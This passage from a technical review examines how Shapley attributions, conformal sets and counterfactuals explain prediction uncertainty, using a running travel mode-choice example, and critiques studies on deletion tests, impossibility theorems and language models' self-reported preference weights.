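$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

which is the average entropy when the other inputs $X_{\bar S}$ take values from the reference data. As Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, explain, a positive attribution means that the input makes this prediction more uncertain than the population average, and a negative one means that it makes it less uncertain.

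The running example uses the same calculation as before, with entropy in place of the probability of driving. The reference car trip again takes 40 minutes and costs €5, and the actual trip takes 30 minutes and costs €6.

| Order | Start | After first change | After second change | Step for time | Step for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, then cost | 1.585 | 1.541 | 1.574 | −0.044 | +0.033 |
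| Cost, then time | 1.585 | 1.576 | 1.574 | −0.001 | −0.009 |
| Average | | | | −0.022 | +0.012 |

The shorter travel time gives the car a lead, making the outcome slightly more predictable. The higher cost reduces that lead. A planner would learn that the cost of driving helps keep the probabilities of the three modes close for this traveller. The sign of the step for cost depends on the order because the reference trip is an exact tie, and any change to a tie lowers the entropy.

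These attributions can't tell the planner whether the trip is rare in the survey, because the entropy of a single model's prediction contains no epistemic part. For that, the analyst has to explain how much the prediction varies across plausible models. In a logit this is simple. The car's lead over the bus depends on a time difference of 15 minutes and a cost difference of €4. With the standard errors from the previous section (0.005 for the time coefficient and 0.05 for the cost coefficient), independent errors and a known constant, the variance of that lead is

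$$(15 \times 0.005)^2 + (4 \times 0.05)^2 = 0.0056 + 0.0400$$

Cost accounts for 88% of the uncertainty in this traveller's forecast. If the planner wants to predict this traveller's choice between car and bus with more certainty, the next survey should therefore aim to estimate the effect of cost more precisely. For someone whose bus takes an hour longer than the car, with the same €4 difference in cost, time would account for 69%. With a neural network, the analyst can compute Shapley values for the variance in predictions across an ensemble. A large value for distance would suggest that the survey contained too few trips of that length.

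Koenen and colleagues extend the entropy method to predictions with several parts, such as the modes someone uses to get to work and back. Suppose a commuter cycles to work half the time and takes the bus otherwise. With their own bike, they have to return the way they came, so the two trips together have 1 bit of entropy. With a bike-share membership, they could choose again for the return trip, and the total could reach 2 bits. Each trip on its own has 1 bit in both cases, so explaining the trips separately would attribute nothing to the membership. The joint method attributes the extra bit to the membership, and can also show that the whole effect is on the return trip.

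### Why a prediction set is long

Researchers have begun to explain conformal predictions too. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) studies how features contribute to conformal prediction intervals, the equivalent of prediction sets for numerical outcomes. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* describes ConformaSight, a method for prediction sets that focuses on the effect of the calibration data. Its measures of coverage and set size account for some classes being more common than others. These measures are averages, so a planner would learn more from them about the calibration group than about one traveller.

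*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that a whole set is harder to explain than a single prediction, especially when the set's members are incompatible. Another difficulty is that set size changes in jumps. In the running example, with a cut-off of 0.28, the reference trip and the actual trip both get all three modes, yet SHAP on set size gives −1 to time and +1 to cost. If time changes first, the bus and train fall to 0.274 and drop out, and the change in cost then brings them back. If cost changes first, the car is at 0.2803 after that change, and all three modes stay in throughout. Raising the cut-off to 0.281 would exclude the car at that step and halve both attributions. A cut-off that comes from a sample of calibration cases can easily move by that much.

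A counterfactual for the set is easier to understand. If the car trip took 25 minutes instead of 30, the set would contain only "car", although the probability of driving would still be just 0.45.

Abeyrathna and Hafver (2025), in *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions*, look for a rule that covers all the uncertain cases. They label each case as certain or uncertain and train a second model, a Tsetlin machine that learns if-then rules, to predict the label. For mode choice, it might find that predictions are uncertain for trips over 20 kilometres by people without a car. The planner could then see immediately whether a traveller belongs to such a group.

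Abeyrathna and Hafver tried this on records of 250 companies, some of which had gone bankrupt. The rule was that a prediction is uncertain if the company's competitiveness is average. But of the companies in that group, 52 had survived and only 4 had gone bankrupt, so the outcome was fairly predictable. The uncertainty came from a probabilistic model that leaned towards bankruptcy and got all 52 survivors wrong, while a separate model made the actual predictions and got them right. They credit the rule with drawing attention to a group that is easy to overlook. It did, but it exposed a fault in the probabilistic model. An analyst who wants to explain a prediction's uncertainty should take the prediction and the uncertainty from the same model.

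### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Explainability Through Uncertainty*, treat the uncertainty estimate itself as an explanation. They class it as local, because each case gets its own estimate, and as model-specific, because the calculation differs between types of model. This is a loose use of the word "explanation". A planner can learn from high epistemic uncertainty that the model had little relevant data for a traveller, but not why it predicted "car".

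Thuy and Benoit propose ranking the cases by total uncertainty and passing the most uncertain ones to a human expert. They tested this on online courses, using a network to predict which students would earn a certificate. They trained the network on 2,000 students from an introductory programming course in autumn 2012, then applied it to other students on the same course, to the next edition of the course, and to a course on the ancient Greek hero at another university.

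| Test group | Single network | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same course, same term | 88.2% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Same course, next edition | 63.9% | 84.4% | 84.9% |
| Greek hero course | 27.9% | 45.1% | 31.0% |

The single network became more confident as the students became less like those it was trained on. On the Greek hero course, so many of its predictions had an entropy of exactly zero that ranking them by entropy was no better than picking at random. Uncertainty rose for dropout and the ensemble, as it should, but the ensemble reached 95% accuracy on that course only after setting aside 95% of the students, so its uncertainty estimate is useful there mainly as a warning against using the model.

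No experts took part in the study. The accuracy figures leave out the cases that the software would pass to an expert, so they don't show how well a person would have handled those cases. With travel choices, it isn't clear who the expert would be. A planner has no more information than the model about whether a traveller has family visiting. The traveller knows, so in practice passing on a case would mean asking them a follow-up question.

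Thuy and Benoit decide how many cases to pass on partly by using a score that counts a decision as correct if the software keeps a right prediction or passes on a wrong one. By this score, it is better to pass on the case of the traveller in the example, because the prediction "car" is wrong 61% of the time. The same holds for everyone whose most likely option has a calibrated probability below 0.5. That could be most of the respondents in the vaccine survey described earlier, where all the models gave the chosen option an average probability of about a third.

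Leaving these people out would also distort a forecast. Suppose 600 travellers have a 0.9 probability of driving and 400 have a 0.39 probability. The expected share of drivers is about 70%, but leaving out the 400 with less certain predictions would raise it to 90%. A planner who needs shares should keep everyone in the forecast and separately examine cases with high epistemic uncertainty, where more data or local knowledge could improve the model.

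### Letting the uncertainty choose the explanation

Zhu and colleagues, in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, object that Thuy and Benoit leave out the usual explanation methods. Their own rule combines these with both kinds of uncertainty:

1. If epistemic uncertainty is high, show no explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training data for this case.
2. If epistemic uncertainty is low and aleatoric uncertainty is high, show a counterfactual.
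3. If both are low, show an attribution.

They reason that an explanation describes the model, and the model represents the world poorly where it had little data. Where data are plentiful but the classes overlap, a small change is often enough to alter the prediction, so a counterfactual should be close to the original case. Attributions there may need many features and may shift with small changes in the inputs. Where the classes are well separated, attributions should be shorter and more stable.

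To test steps 2 and 3, they used ten public tabular datasets of 150 to 596 cases each, on subjects such as breast cancer, types of glass and wine. The classifier gives each new case the most common label among the seven most similar training cases. The counterfactual is the nearest training case with a different label. To measure the stability of a SHAP explanation $\phi(x)$, they took 30 slightly altered versions $x'$ of each case and computed

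$$L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

which is large if a small change in the inputs can change the explanation a lot.

They measured aleatoric uncertainty in three main ways: from the labels of the seven nearest neighbours, from the distances to the centre of each class, and from the entropy split in a random forest. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the ten datasets. If the rule is right, the correlations should be negative for distance and positive for instability.

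| Measure of aleatoric uncertainty | Distance to the counterfactual | Instability of SHAP | Instability of SHAP, without the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −0.89 to −0.45 | −0.31 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.68 |
| Class centres | −0.73 to −0.04 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Random forest | −0.69 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.56 | 0.07 to 0.44 |

The distance figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data. The SHAP figures come from only five splits, because SHAP took too long to compute.

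The strongest result, for nearest neighbours and distance, is close to true by definition. If the seven neighbours have mixed labels, the uncertainty is high and the nearest case with a different label must be one of the seven. If all seven share a label, the uncertainty is low and that case must be further away than all of them. The correlation mostly shows that both measures depend on the same nearby cases.

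The random forest is a fairer test because it measures the uncertainty separately from the classifier. The correlation is −0.3 or weaker in eight of the ten datasets, and two of these have the wrong sign, with correlations of 0.15 for the glass data and 0.30 for a set of radar signals. Zhu and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation for every dataset, including these two. They also appear to have calculated the p-values by pooling the 100 runs as if each had new data, although all the runs reuse the same few hundred cases.

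The evidence on SHAP is more consistent. With the forest measure, explanations were less stable at high aleatoric uncertainty in all ten datasets, though the link was mostly modest. Excluding the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty strengthened the link in eight datasets with the nearest-neighbour measure, but with the forest measure it strengthened the link in four and weakened it in five.

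### The rule applied to travel choices

The instability of attributions depends partly on whether they are measured on the utility or probability scale. On a logit's utility scale, a small change in travel time changes the attribution for travel time by the same amount whether the predicted probability of driving is 0.5 or 0.99. On the probability scale, the effect is largest at 0.5. An analyst who finds that attributions are unstable for travellers with uncertain predictions can switch to the utility scale before giving up on them.

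Entropy is also a poor measure of how close a counterfactual is when there are more than two options. The traveller in the example has an entropy of 1.57 bits, and the prediction changes if the train becomes just over five minutes faster. A traveller with probabilities of 0.48 for car, 0.48 for bus and 0.04 for train has a lower entropy, 1.20 bits, but almost any change would alter the prediction. The gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options would be a better criterion.

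A larger problem for mode choice is that aleatoric uncertainty is often high for almost everyone. The example traveller's entropy is 99% of the maximum for three options. In data like this, a fixed threshold would select counterfactuals for most travellers, so the explanation would hardly be adapted to the individual. The selection would vary more in data like the West Yorkshire trips, where the models gave the chosen option an average probability above 0.8. A relative threshold, such as the median, would select each type of explanation for half the travellers in any dataset, but the model might still give the options nearly equal probabilities for travellers with "low" uncertainty.

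Epistemic uncertainty has the opposite problem. In the ensemble of three logits described earlier, it was only 0.003 bits, although the forecast share of drivers ranged from 36% to 43%. Even a threshold that looks small might therefore never reject an explanation. Zhu and colleagues plot how many explanations different thresholds would reject, but they leave the choice of threshold to the user.

Their counterfactuals also suit choice data poorly. They use real training cases so that each counterfactual is realistic, and they assume that every feature can change. In a travel survey, the nearest case with a different label is another person. The explanation for a 35-year-old driver might be a 58-year-old train passenger who has no car and lives next to a station. The driver can't become that passenger, and a planner can't bring about that change with a new timetable. The search should hold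 age, income and similar facts constant and vary only what the user could change, such as fares and departure times.

People with the same recorded data choose differently, so the nearest case could easily be a train passenger whose recorded data match the driver's exactly. The method would then offer a counterfactual with no change in the inputs. The model would predict "car" for both people, so the pair would illustrate aleatoric uncertainty without explaining the prediction. A counterfactual has to change the model's prediction, and the analyst can ensure this by searching for a case with a different predicted choice rather than a different recorded choice.

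Zhu and colleagues give two examples to support withholding explanations when uncertainty is high. In the glass data, they took the test case with the highest epistemic uncertainty. SHAP ranked barium and refractive index as its most important features, but a plot of these two showed that the case was unlike the training data. They also trained an image network on 2,000 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, to keep it from performing too well. For the most uncertain test image, the counterfactual made no sense. These examples make the rule plausible, but they don't show how many useful explanations it would withhold or how many bad ones it would let through, and nobody tested it on users.

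*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* points out that explaining a highly uncertain prediction can create false confidence in it, which is a good reason to withhold some explanations. For a traveller using an app, a plain message that the model has seen few trips like this one may well be better than a chart. But an analyst checking the model needs to see the attributions even when the predictions are uncertain. If the network relies on something absurd for long rural trips, a rule that withholds those attributions would hide the fault from the analyst.

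The type of explanation should depend mainly on what the user wants to know. A planner who asks what a fare cut would do needs a counterfactual, even if the model predicts the current choice with near certainty. Even if the model gives the three modes almost equal probabilities, a traveller who asks which of their details mattered needs an attribution. The system can still use epistemic uncertainty to decide when to add a warning to either explanation.

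## Whether the explanation is faithful to the model

An attribution or a counterfactual can suit the user's question and still misrepresent the model. This is hard to notice because an unfaithful explanation may match how travellers actually behave, stay the same from run to run and sound right to the reader.

### Faithful, true, stable and convincing

Suppose a network predicts that a commuter will drive, using only the commuter's postcode. An explanation that cites the car's shorter travel time isn't faithful, because the network never used travel time. This holds even if the commuter did choose the car for its speed and most planners would find the explanation convincing. A faithful explanation would cite the postcode, though few readers would find it convincing and the commuter might well keep driving after moving to another postcode.

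An explanation can easily be stable without being faithful to the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give the example of an explanation that names the largest input value, whatever the model. Retraining the model would never change this explanation. They also point out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful but useless, such as one that only repeats the prediction.

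A faithful explanation can also be unstable. If one training run produces a network that relies on travel time and the next produces one that relies on distance, faithful explanations of the two must differ.

### Deleting the inputs that supposedly matter

In a deletion test, the analyst replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest with neutral values and measures how much the prediction changes. If the model relied on those inputs, the prediction should change more than when the analyst replaces inputs at random. In the running example, SHAP gave the car's travel time a larger attribution than its cost. Replacing the 30-minute travel time with the reference trip's 40 minutes lowers the probability of driving from 0.39 to 0.28, while replacing the €6 cost with €5 raises it from 0.39 to 0.45. The change is larger for time (11 percentage points) than for cost (6), so SHAP's ranking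 passes the test.

Balfaqih and Arief ran this test on their freight models. Of 10,324 records of medical shipments from a US aid programme, they kept the 5,964 with usable data, about 76% of which went by air. They left out freight cost and pack price because these nearly reveal the mode. They trained six models: a logistic regression, three neural networks of increasing size, a random forest and a gradient boosting model similar to XGBoost. They trained each model 100 times, each time on a different random 80% of the data, and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy ranged from 83.3% for the smallest network to 86.8% for the random forest. To save computing time, they tested the explanations on only the first 20 of the 100 replications.

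| Inputs replaced | Average change in the probability of air | Range across the six models | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 14.0 to 24.4 | 22.5% |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 9.2 to 23.7 | 17.8% |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 3.5 to 7.2 | 5.2% |

Both methods clearly find inputs that the models use. The SHAP ranking beat each of 20 random orders for every model in every replication.

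Random deletion is a weak baseline, though. Most of the 47 inputs are indicators for single countries, and 14 of the 38 countries had fewer than 20 shipments. Five inputs picked at random will usually include several that hardly matter, so a ranking can do better by finding only a few of the important ones. The test also measures only the absolute change in the probability, so the results would be the same if a faulty program reversed the sign of every SHAP value. Balfaqih and Arief appear to have used one ranking per trained model rather than one per shipment. If so, their result supports charts of average importance more than explanations of single shipments.

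An average can also hide groups for whom the explanations are poor. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites research that found post-hoc explanations of neural networks are often less faithful for some groups than for others. An analyst could check by running the deletion test separately for city and rural travellers.

Deletion can also miss an input when another input is enough to produce the same prediction. Suppose a model predicts "car" whenever a trip is longer than 10 kilometres or the bus takes more than 40 minutes. For a 20-kilometre trip with an hour-long bus ride, replacing either input alone doesn't change the prediction, although the model uses both.

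### Trips that could not occur

To delete an input, the analyst has to replace it with another value. Balfaqih and Arief first used the average from the training data. But 43 of their inputs can only be 0 or 1, so this produced impossible values, such as one-eighth for the input that indicates whether a shipment is bound for Nigeria. They then repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data, which keeps every indicator at 0 or 1 but can still mark one shipment as bound for two countries. The gap remained, at 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random deletion.

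The same problem arises in mode choice because time, distance and cost rise and fall together. It affects SHAP as well as the deletion test, because SHAP also mixes values from different trips. Suppose every car trip in a survey runs at 30 kilometres an hour. One network subtracts 0.05 from the car's utility for each minute and ignores distance. Another subtracts 0.10 for each kilometre and ignores time. To explain a 15-kilometre trip against a 20-kilometre reference, SHAP runs each network on four combinations of time and distance.

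| Time and distance | Possible at 30 km/h? | Effect on utility in the time network | Effect on utility in the distance network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 min, 20 km | yes | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 30 min, 15 km | yes | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 30 min, 20 km | no | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| 40 min, 15 km | no | −2.0 | −1.5 |

SHAP gives time +0.50 and distance 0 in the time network, and time 0 and distance +0.50 in the distance network. Each explanation is faithful to its network. But the two networks make the same prediction for every trip in the survey, so the attributions differ only because the networks' predictions differ for trips that nobody made.

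For forecasts on the same roads, the difference doesn't matter. But a new road could cut the 15-kilometre trip to 20 minutes, which was impossible on the old roads. With the other values from the running example, the time network's probability of driving would then rise from 0.39 to 0.51, while the distance network's would stay at 0.39. The survey can't show which is right, because time and distance never varied separately in it.

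Günther and colleagues prove a related result for a simple class of models with two inputs that are always equal. Someone can change such a model's SHAP values without changing any real prediction by altering its outputs for cases where the two inputs differ, which never occur. This is worrying if the provider of the explanation has something to hide. Jessica Hullman, in a blog post about a talk by Günther's co-author Ulrike von Luxburg, gives the example of a company that has refused someone a loan and has little motive to reveal the actual reason.

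One remedy is to draw only replacement values that fit the rest of the trip. But Merrick and Taly's hiring example showed that SHAP may then attribute part of a prediction to an input that the model does not use.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The freight models differed in which inputs mattered most, much as the two networks above do. Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's SHAP importance over the 20 replications and compared the top five inputs. They measured overlap as the number of shared inputs divided by the number of distinct inputs across both lists, so two lists with three inputs in common score 3/7, or 0.43. The average over the 15 pairs of models was 0.44. One pair scored 0.11 because it had only one input in common.

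The logistic regression and the two smaller networks relied heavily on destination, especially Nigeria and Zambia, and on product type. The largest network and the two tree models relied more on quantity, unit price, weight and value.

This disagreement is compatible with the deletion results, because the deletion test compares each list only with the model it came from. A list can be right about the random forest and wrong about the logistic regression. Balfaqih and Arief conclude that the disagreement reflects real differences between the models rather than artefacts of the explanation methods. They are probably right about most of it, but the test is too lenient to rule out some errors in the explanations.

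Retraining the same type of model also changed the lists. The average overlap between replications was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, but 0.38 for one of the neural networks. Over all 47 inputs, the logistic regression had the most stable ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. The tree models scored 0.76 to 0.79 because the many inputs they barely use, at the bottom of the ranking, changed order between replications.

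Balfaqih and Arief advise acting only on inputs that rank highest in every candidate model, such as quantity and the Nigeria indicator, and treating the others as hypotheses to check. This suits a team still deciding what to believe about freight, but a team that already uses one of the models needs to know what that model relies on, even if no other model does.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that correlated inputs make some conflict of this kind unavoidable. They call a ranking of inputs faithful if it matches the model's attributions, stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained, and complete if it orders every pair of inputs without ties. Suppose two equally good models rank time and distance in opposite orders. A faithful and complete ranking must then change from one model to the other, so it isn't stable. The core proof assumes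 only that such pairs of models exist. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

Their remedy is to average the importance scores of many retrained models and report a tie between inputs that are interchangeable. For two inputs that are not, the number of models needed is

$$M = \left\lceil 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \right\rceil$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two inputs' scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. If the gap is half as large as its standard deviation, the analyst needs 11 models, which leaves a chance of about 5% that the average puts the two inputs in the wrong order. The average describes the models as a group, so it can still misreport the one network that a planner uses.

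### Known answers and random models

Analysts can also test an explanation method on a model whose correct attributions they can work out. Balfaqih and Arief compared their Kernel SHAP values for the logistic regression with values from the exact formula and found differences of less than 0.000005. This makes a programming error unlikely, but it doesn't show that SHAP describes a neural network well, because the exact formula also relies on SHAP's definition of a correct attribution.

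The right answer is least controversial for additive models, in which the output is a sum of separate functions $g_j$ of each input. A logit's utility is one example. Günther and colleagues note that SHAP, in the version that fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones, then gives

$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[g_j(X_j)\big]$$

which is the input's own contribution minus its average contribution. According to Jessica Hullman's post, von Luxburg warned against taking much comfort from this. In a complex model, the effect of each input depends on many others, and standard SHAP averages over all those interactions. The method therefore works best where users need it least.

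Analysts can also simulate choices from known preferences, train a network on those choices and compare its explanations with the preferences, as Alwosheel and colleagues did. A mismatch is hard to interpret because the network may not have learned the preferences, in which case a faithful explanation should differ from them.

In a randomisation check, the analyst replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and computes the explanation again. If the explanation barely changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. Suppose the random coefficients for the running example are +0.03 per minute and −0.10 per euro. On the utility scale, the SHAP value for time changes from +0.50 to −0.30 and the value for cost from −0.25 to −0.10, so SHAP passes. A stock sentence such as "People drive because it is quicker" would stay the same and fail. Passing is only weak evidence that an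 explanation is faithful, because the faulty program that reverses every sign would pass too.

### What an attribution says about nearby trips

Even from an exact attribution, the user may learn little about how the model would respond to a change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study questions such as whether a slightly higher value of one input would raise the prediction. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. They call a method complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction for the reference data. They call it linear if, in an additive model, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own function.

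The theorem needs two assumptions. The reference data must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to contain models that behave in any given way near the case and bend freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify. Bilodeau and colleagues then prove that for any attribution and any behaviour near the case, some model in the class has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than random guessing:

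$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that the model has, and specificity is the worst-case chance of ruling out one that it doesn't have. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each.

Suppose a car trip costs €6 and the reference cost is €5. In the logit, each extra euro lowers utility by 0.25, so the attribution is −0.25. Suppose also that in a network, utility falls by 0.50 as the cost rises from €5 to €5.50, then rises by 0.50 per euro. Utility at €6 is then 0.25 lower than at €5, so the attribution is the same. But making the trip 10 cents cheaper would raise the car's utility in the logit and lower it in the network.

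A user who knows that the model is a logit doesn't have this problem. They can divide the attribution of −0.25 by the €1 difference to get the coefficient, which gives the effect of any other change in cost. The theorem also concerns the worst model in the class, and training on real data may rarely produce a network as odd as the one above.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether an attribution's sign and size showed which direction of change in the input would raise the output, and whether its size alone showed that the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, which makes sense because they measure local slopes.

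However, the test of direction is unfair to SHAP, because the sign of a SHAP value depends on which side of the reference the trip lies, as the running example showed for travel time. SHAP would do badly on this test even with a plain logit. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the test because other researchers read the sign as the direction of the model's response. The result is good evidence against that reading, but weaker evidence that SHAP values contain no information about a network's response. This objection applies less to the test of sensitivity, which ignores the sign.

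They advise running the model on the changes that interest the user. They calculate that for ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether 5% changes in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%, with a success rate above 90%, provided the output can't jump too abruptly. Many questions about mode choice need far fewer runs. For example, eleven runs show how the probability of driving changes as travel time increases from 25 to 35 minutes in one-minute steps.

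Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different definition. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases that the prediction alone left open. This is a weak requirement, but SHAP does not meet it for decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP fails even for additive models built from such trees, although it recovers every input's contribution exactly. If the function can jump anywhere, a user who knows what a 30-minute travel time contributes to the prediction for this trip can infer nothing about 31 minutes.

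SHAP becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the depth of the tree. The proof uses samples of more than $2^K$ cases for trees of depth $K$, so more than 64 for a depth of six. A boosted model that adds up 100 such trees is equivalent to one tree with up to 600 levels. The guarantee still holds in principle, but at 600 levels the proof uses more than $2^{600}$ cases, far more than any dataset could contain.

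Counterfactuals have a similar limitation. If the model is very flexible, a counterfactual that changes the prediction gives no information about how the model treats any other trip. The closest possible counterfactual is more informative, because no smaller change would have altered the prediction. Software that searches by trial and error can't guarantee that it has found the closest one.

### When an irrelevant input gets the credit

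*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) argues that Shapley values are the wrong measure of importance, however precisely the software computes them. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows why, using a small model with two yes/no inputs, A and B.

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
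| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the top row, A is 1, and as long as it stays 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of B. Yet if all four combinations are equally likely, SHAP gives 0 to A and +0.25 to B. A gets 0 because learning it first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, learning it after B lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and these two changes cancel out.

Marques-Silva and Huang call an input irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. In their example with four yes/no inputs, the irrelevant input gets a Shapley value of 0.17 and each of the three relevant ones gets −0.12.

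They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no inputs. In 62% of them, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one case. This figure makes the problem look more common than it is, because each function has 16 cases and one is enough for it to count. By their counts, the problem occurred in no more than about 10% of all cases, and an irrelevant input ranked first in only 0.16%. Few of these functions resemble anything a model would learn from a travel survey. But *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also reports misleading rankings for publicly available classifiers.

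A defender of SHAP can reply that SHAP divides up the gap between this output and the average output, while the logical definition identifies which inputs guarantee the output. A planner may care more about the gap. Suppose the car trip in the running example can cost between €4 and €6.90 and take between 20 and 60 minutes, and everything else is fixed. With a travel time of 30 minutes, "car" remains the most likely choice at any of those costs, so cost is irrelevant to the prediction under the logical definition. But the probability of driving falls from 0.51 at €4 to 0.34 at €6.90, which matters a great deal for a forecast. Létoffé and colleagues can account for this drop by treating outputs as the same only if they differ by less than a chosen amount. With a limit of five percentage points on the probability, cost becomes relevant.

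Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula in their own remedy. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the fault to the quantity the formula divides, the expected output given the known inputs, and replaces it with quantities that depend on whether the known inputs guarantee the prediction. With one that is 1 when they do and 0 when they don't, A gets 1 and B gets 0 in the example above. These replacements are at least as hard to compute as the original. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead drops the requirement that the attributions add up to the gap, calling that requirement too restrictive.

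### A narrow interval around the wrong number

An interval for an attribution measures variation around whatever the method estimates. Let $\hat\phi$ be the attribution the software reports, $\phi$ the value it would settle on with unlimited samples and data, and $q$ the quantity the user wants to know. The user's error is

$$\hat\phi - q = (\hat\phi - \phi) + (\phi - q)$$

The interval covers only the first bracket. More samples or survey data shrink that bracket, and therefore the interval, but don't change the second bracket.

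In the model with inputs A and B, a user might want to know how the output would differ if A were 0. It would be 1.5 instead of 1, so the effect of A in this case is −0.5, but A's SHAP value is exactly 0. With enough samples, BayesSHAP would give an interval of almost no width around 0, and retraining would make no difference if it produced the same model each time. The interval would be correct for the SHAP value but useless for answering this user's question.

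The critics' results don't depend on sampling error either. Günther and colleagues assume that the user receives the true SHAP values, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to exact attributions, so adding an interval around a SHAP value could not remove the problems they describe.

The freight study shows how stable results can mislead. An analyst might fit a logistic regression as a readable stand-in for the gradient boosting model. The regression's importance ranking was the most stable of the six, so repeated training could well give narrow intervals. But those intervals would surround large importance values for the destination countries, while the boosting model relies more on quantity and price.

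A faithful attribution can have a wide interval, since retrained models may really differ. The analyst has to check faithfulness separately, or compute the interval for the quantity the user wants. For a planner considering a €1 cut in the bus fare, that means applying the cut in every model of an ensemble. With cost coefficients of −0.20, −0.25 and −0.30, the example traveller's probability of taking the bus rises by 4, 5.5 and 7 percentage points. This range describes the models' response directly, so it doesn't depend on how SHAP divides credit among the features.

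### Reasons written by a language model

A language model that predicts travel choices can also generate an explanation, such as "She will take the train because the ticket is cheaper." The model generates this sentence in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the ticket price determined the prediction. The process also doesn't guarantee that a statement like "I am 80% confident" reflects the model's uncertainty about the prediction.

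According to *Personalized Decision Modeling* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a language model's reasoning about mode choice tends to default to cost and time and to overlook personal preferences, such as loyalty to a rail pass or a dislike of changing trains. Explanations based on cost and time are likely to sound convincing because most people would give the same reasons. An explanation that mentions only these two factors could therefore be a faithful account of a poor prediction, or a stock phrase unrelated to it.

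In ATHENA, Zhao and colleagues' system, a language model proposes a utility formula for each demographic group, then writes and refines a description of each person's preferences. On Swiss rail and car trips and on vaccine choices, its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was at least 6.5% higher than that of the best competing model. Removing either the formula or the personal description lowered performance by at least 18%. Like a deletion test on the whole system, this shows that both parts affect the predictions. But a language model makes the final prediction after reading them, so the formula can't show exactly why it predicted "train" for one traveller.

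Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested stated reasons against known preferences. They invented 100 people, each choosing between two options of one kind, such as two condos or two refrigerators. For each person, they drew random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as a condo's ceiling height. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices per person without showing them the weights. After training, they had the models make 50 new choices for each person and estimated the weights behind those choices with a logistic regression, much as an analyst estimates a logit from a travel survey.

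In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from the choices.

| Model | Before learning the choices | After learning the choices | After practice at reporting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

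The models can't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and the untrained versions scored at or barely above chance. For the last column, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half of the invented people and tested them on the other half. This training also improved the models' reports about preferences they had before the experiment.

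A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the estimated ones, and 0.75 means about 56%. The true agreement may be somewhat better, because weights estimated from 50 choices contain errors. But a correlation ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its real size would still have a correlation of 1. The reports also concerned general preferences, not the reason for a particular choice. Both models date from 2024, so these results may not hold for newer ones.

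A planner could adapt this method to a language model that predicts travel choices. The planner would give the model several hundred trips with varied fares and travel times, fit a logit to its answers and compute the implied value of time. If the model's explanation lists cost as the main factor but its answers imply a value of time of €60 an hour, the explanation is suspect.

The planner can check the explanation of a single prediction by editing the description. If the model's explanation for predicting "train" is that the traveller has a rail pass, the planner can remove the pass and ask again in a new conversation. If the prediction stays the same, the pass was probably not decisive, although, as in any deletion test, something else in the description may have taken its place.

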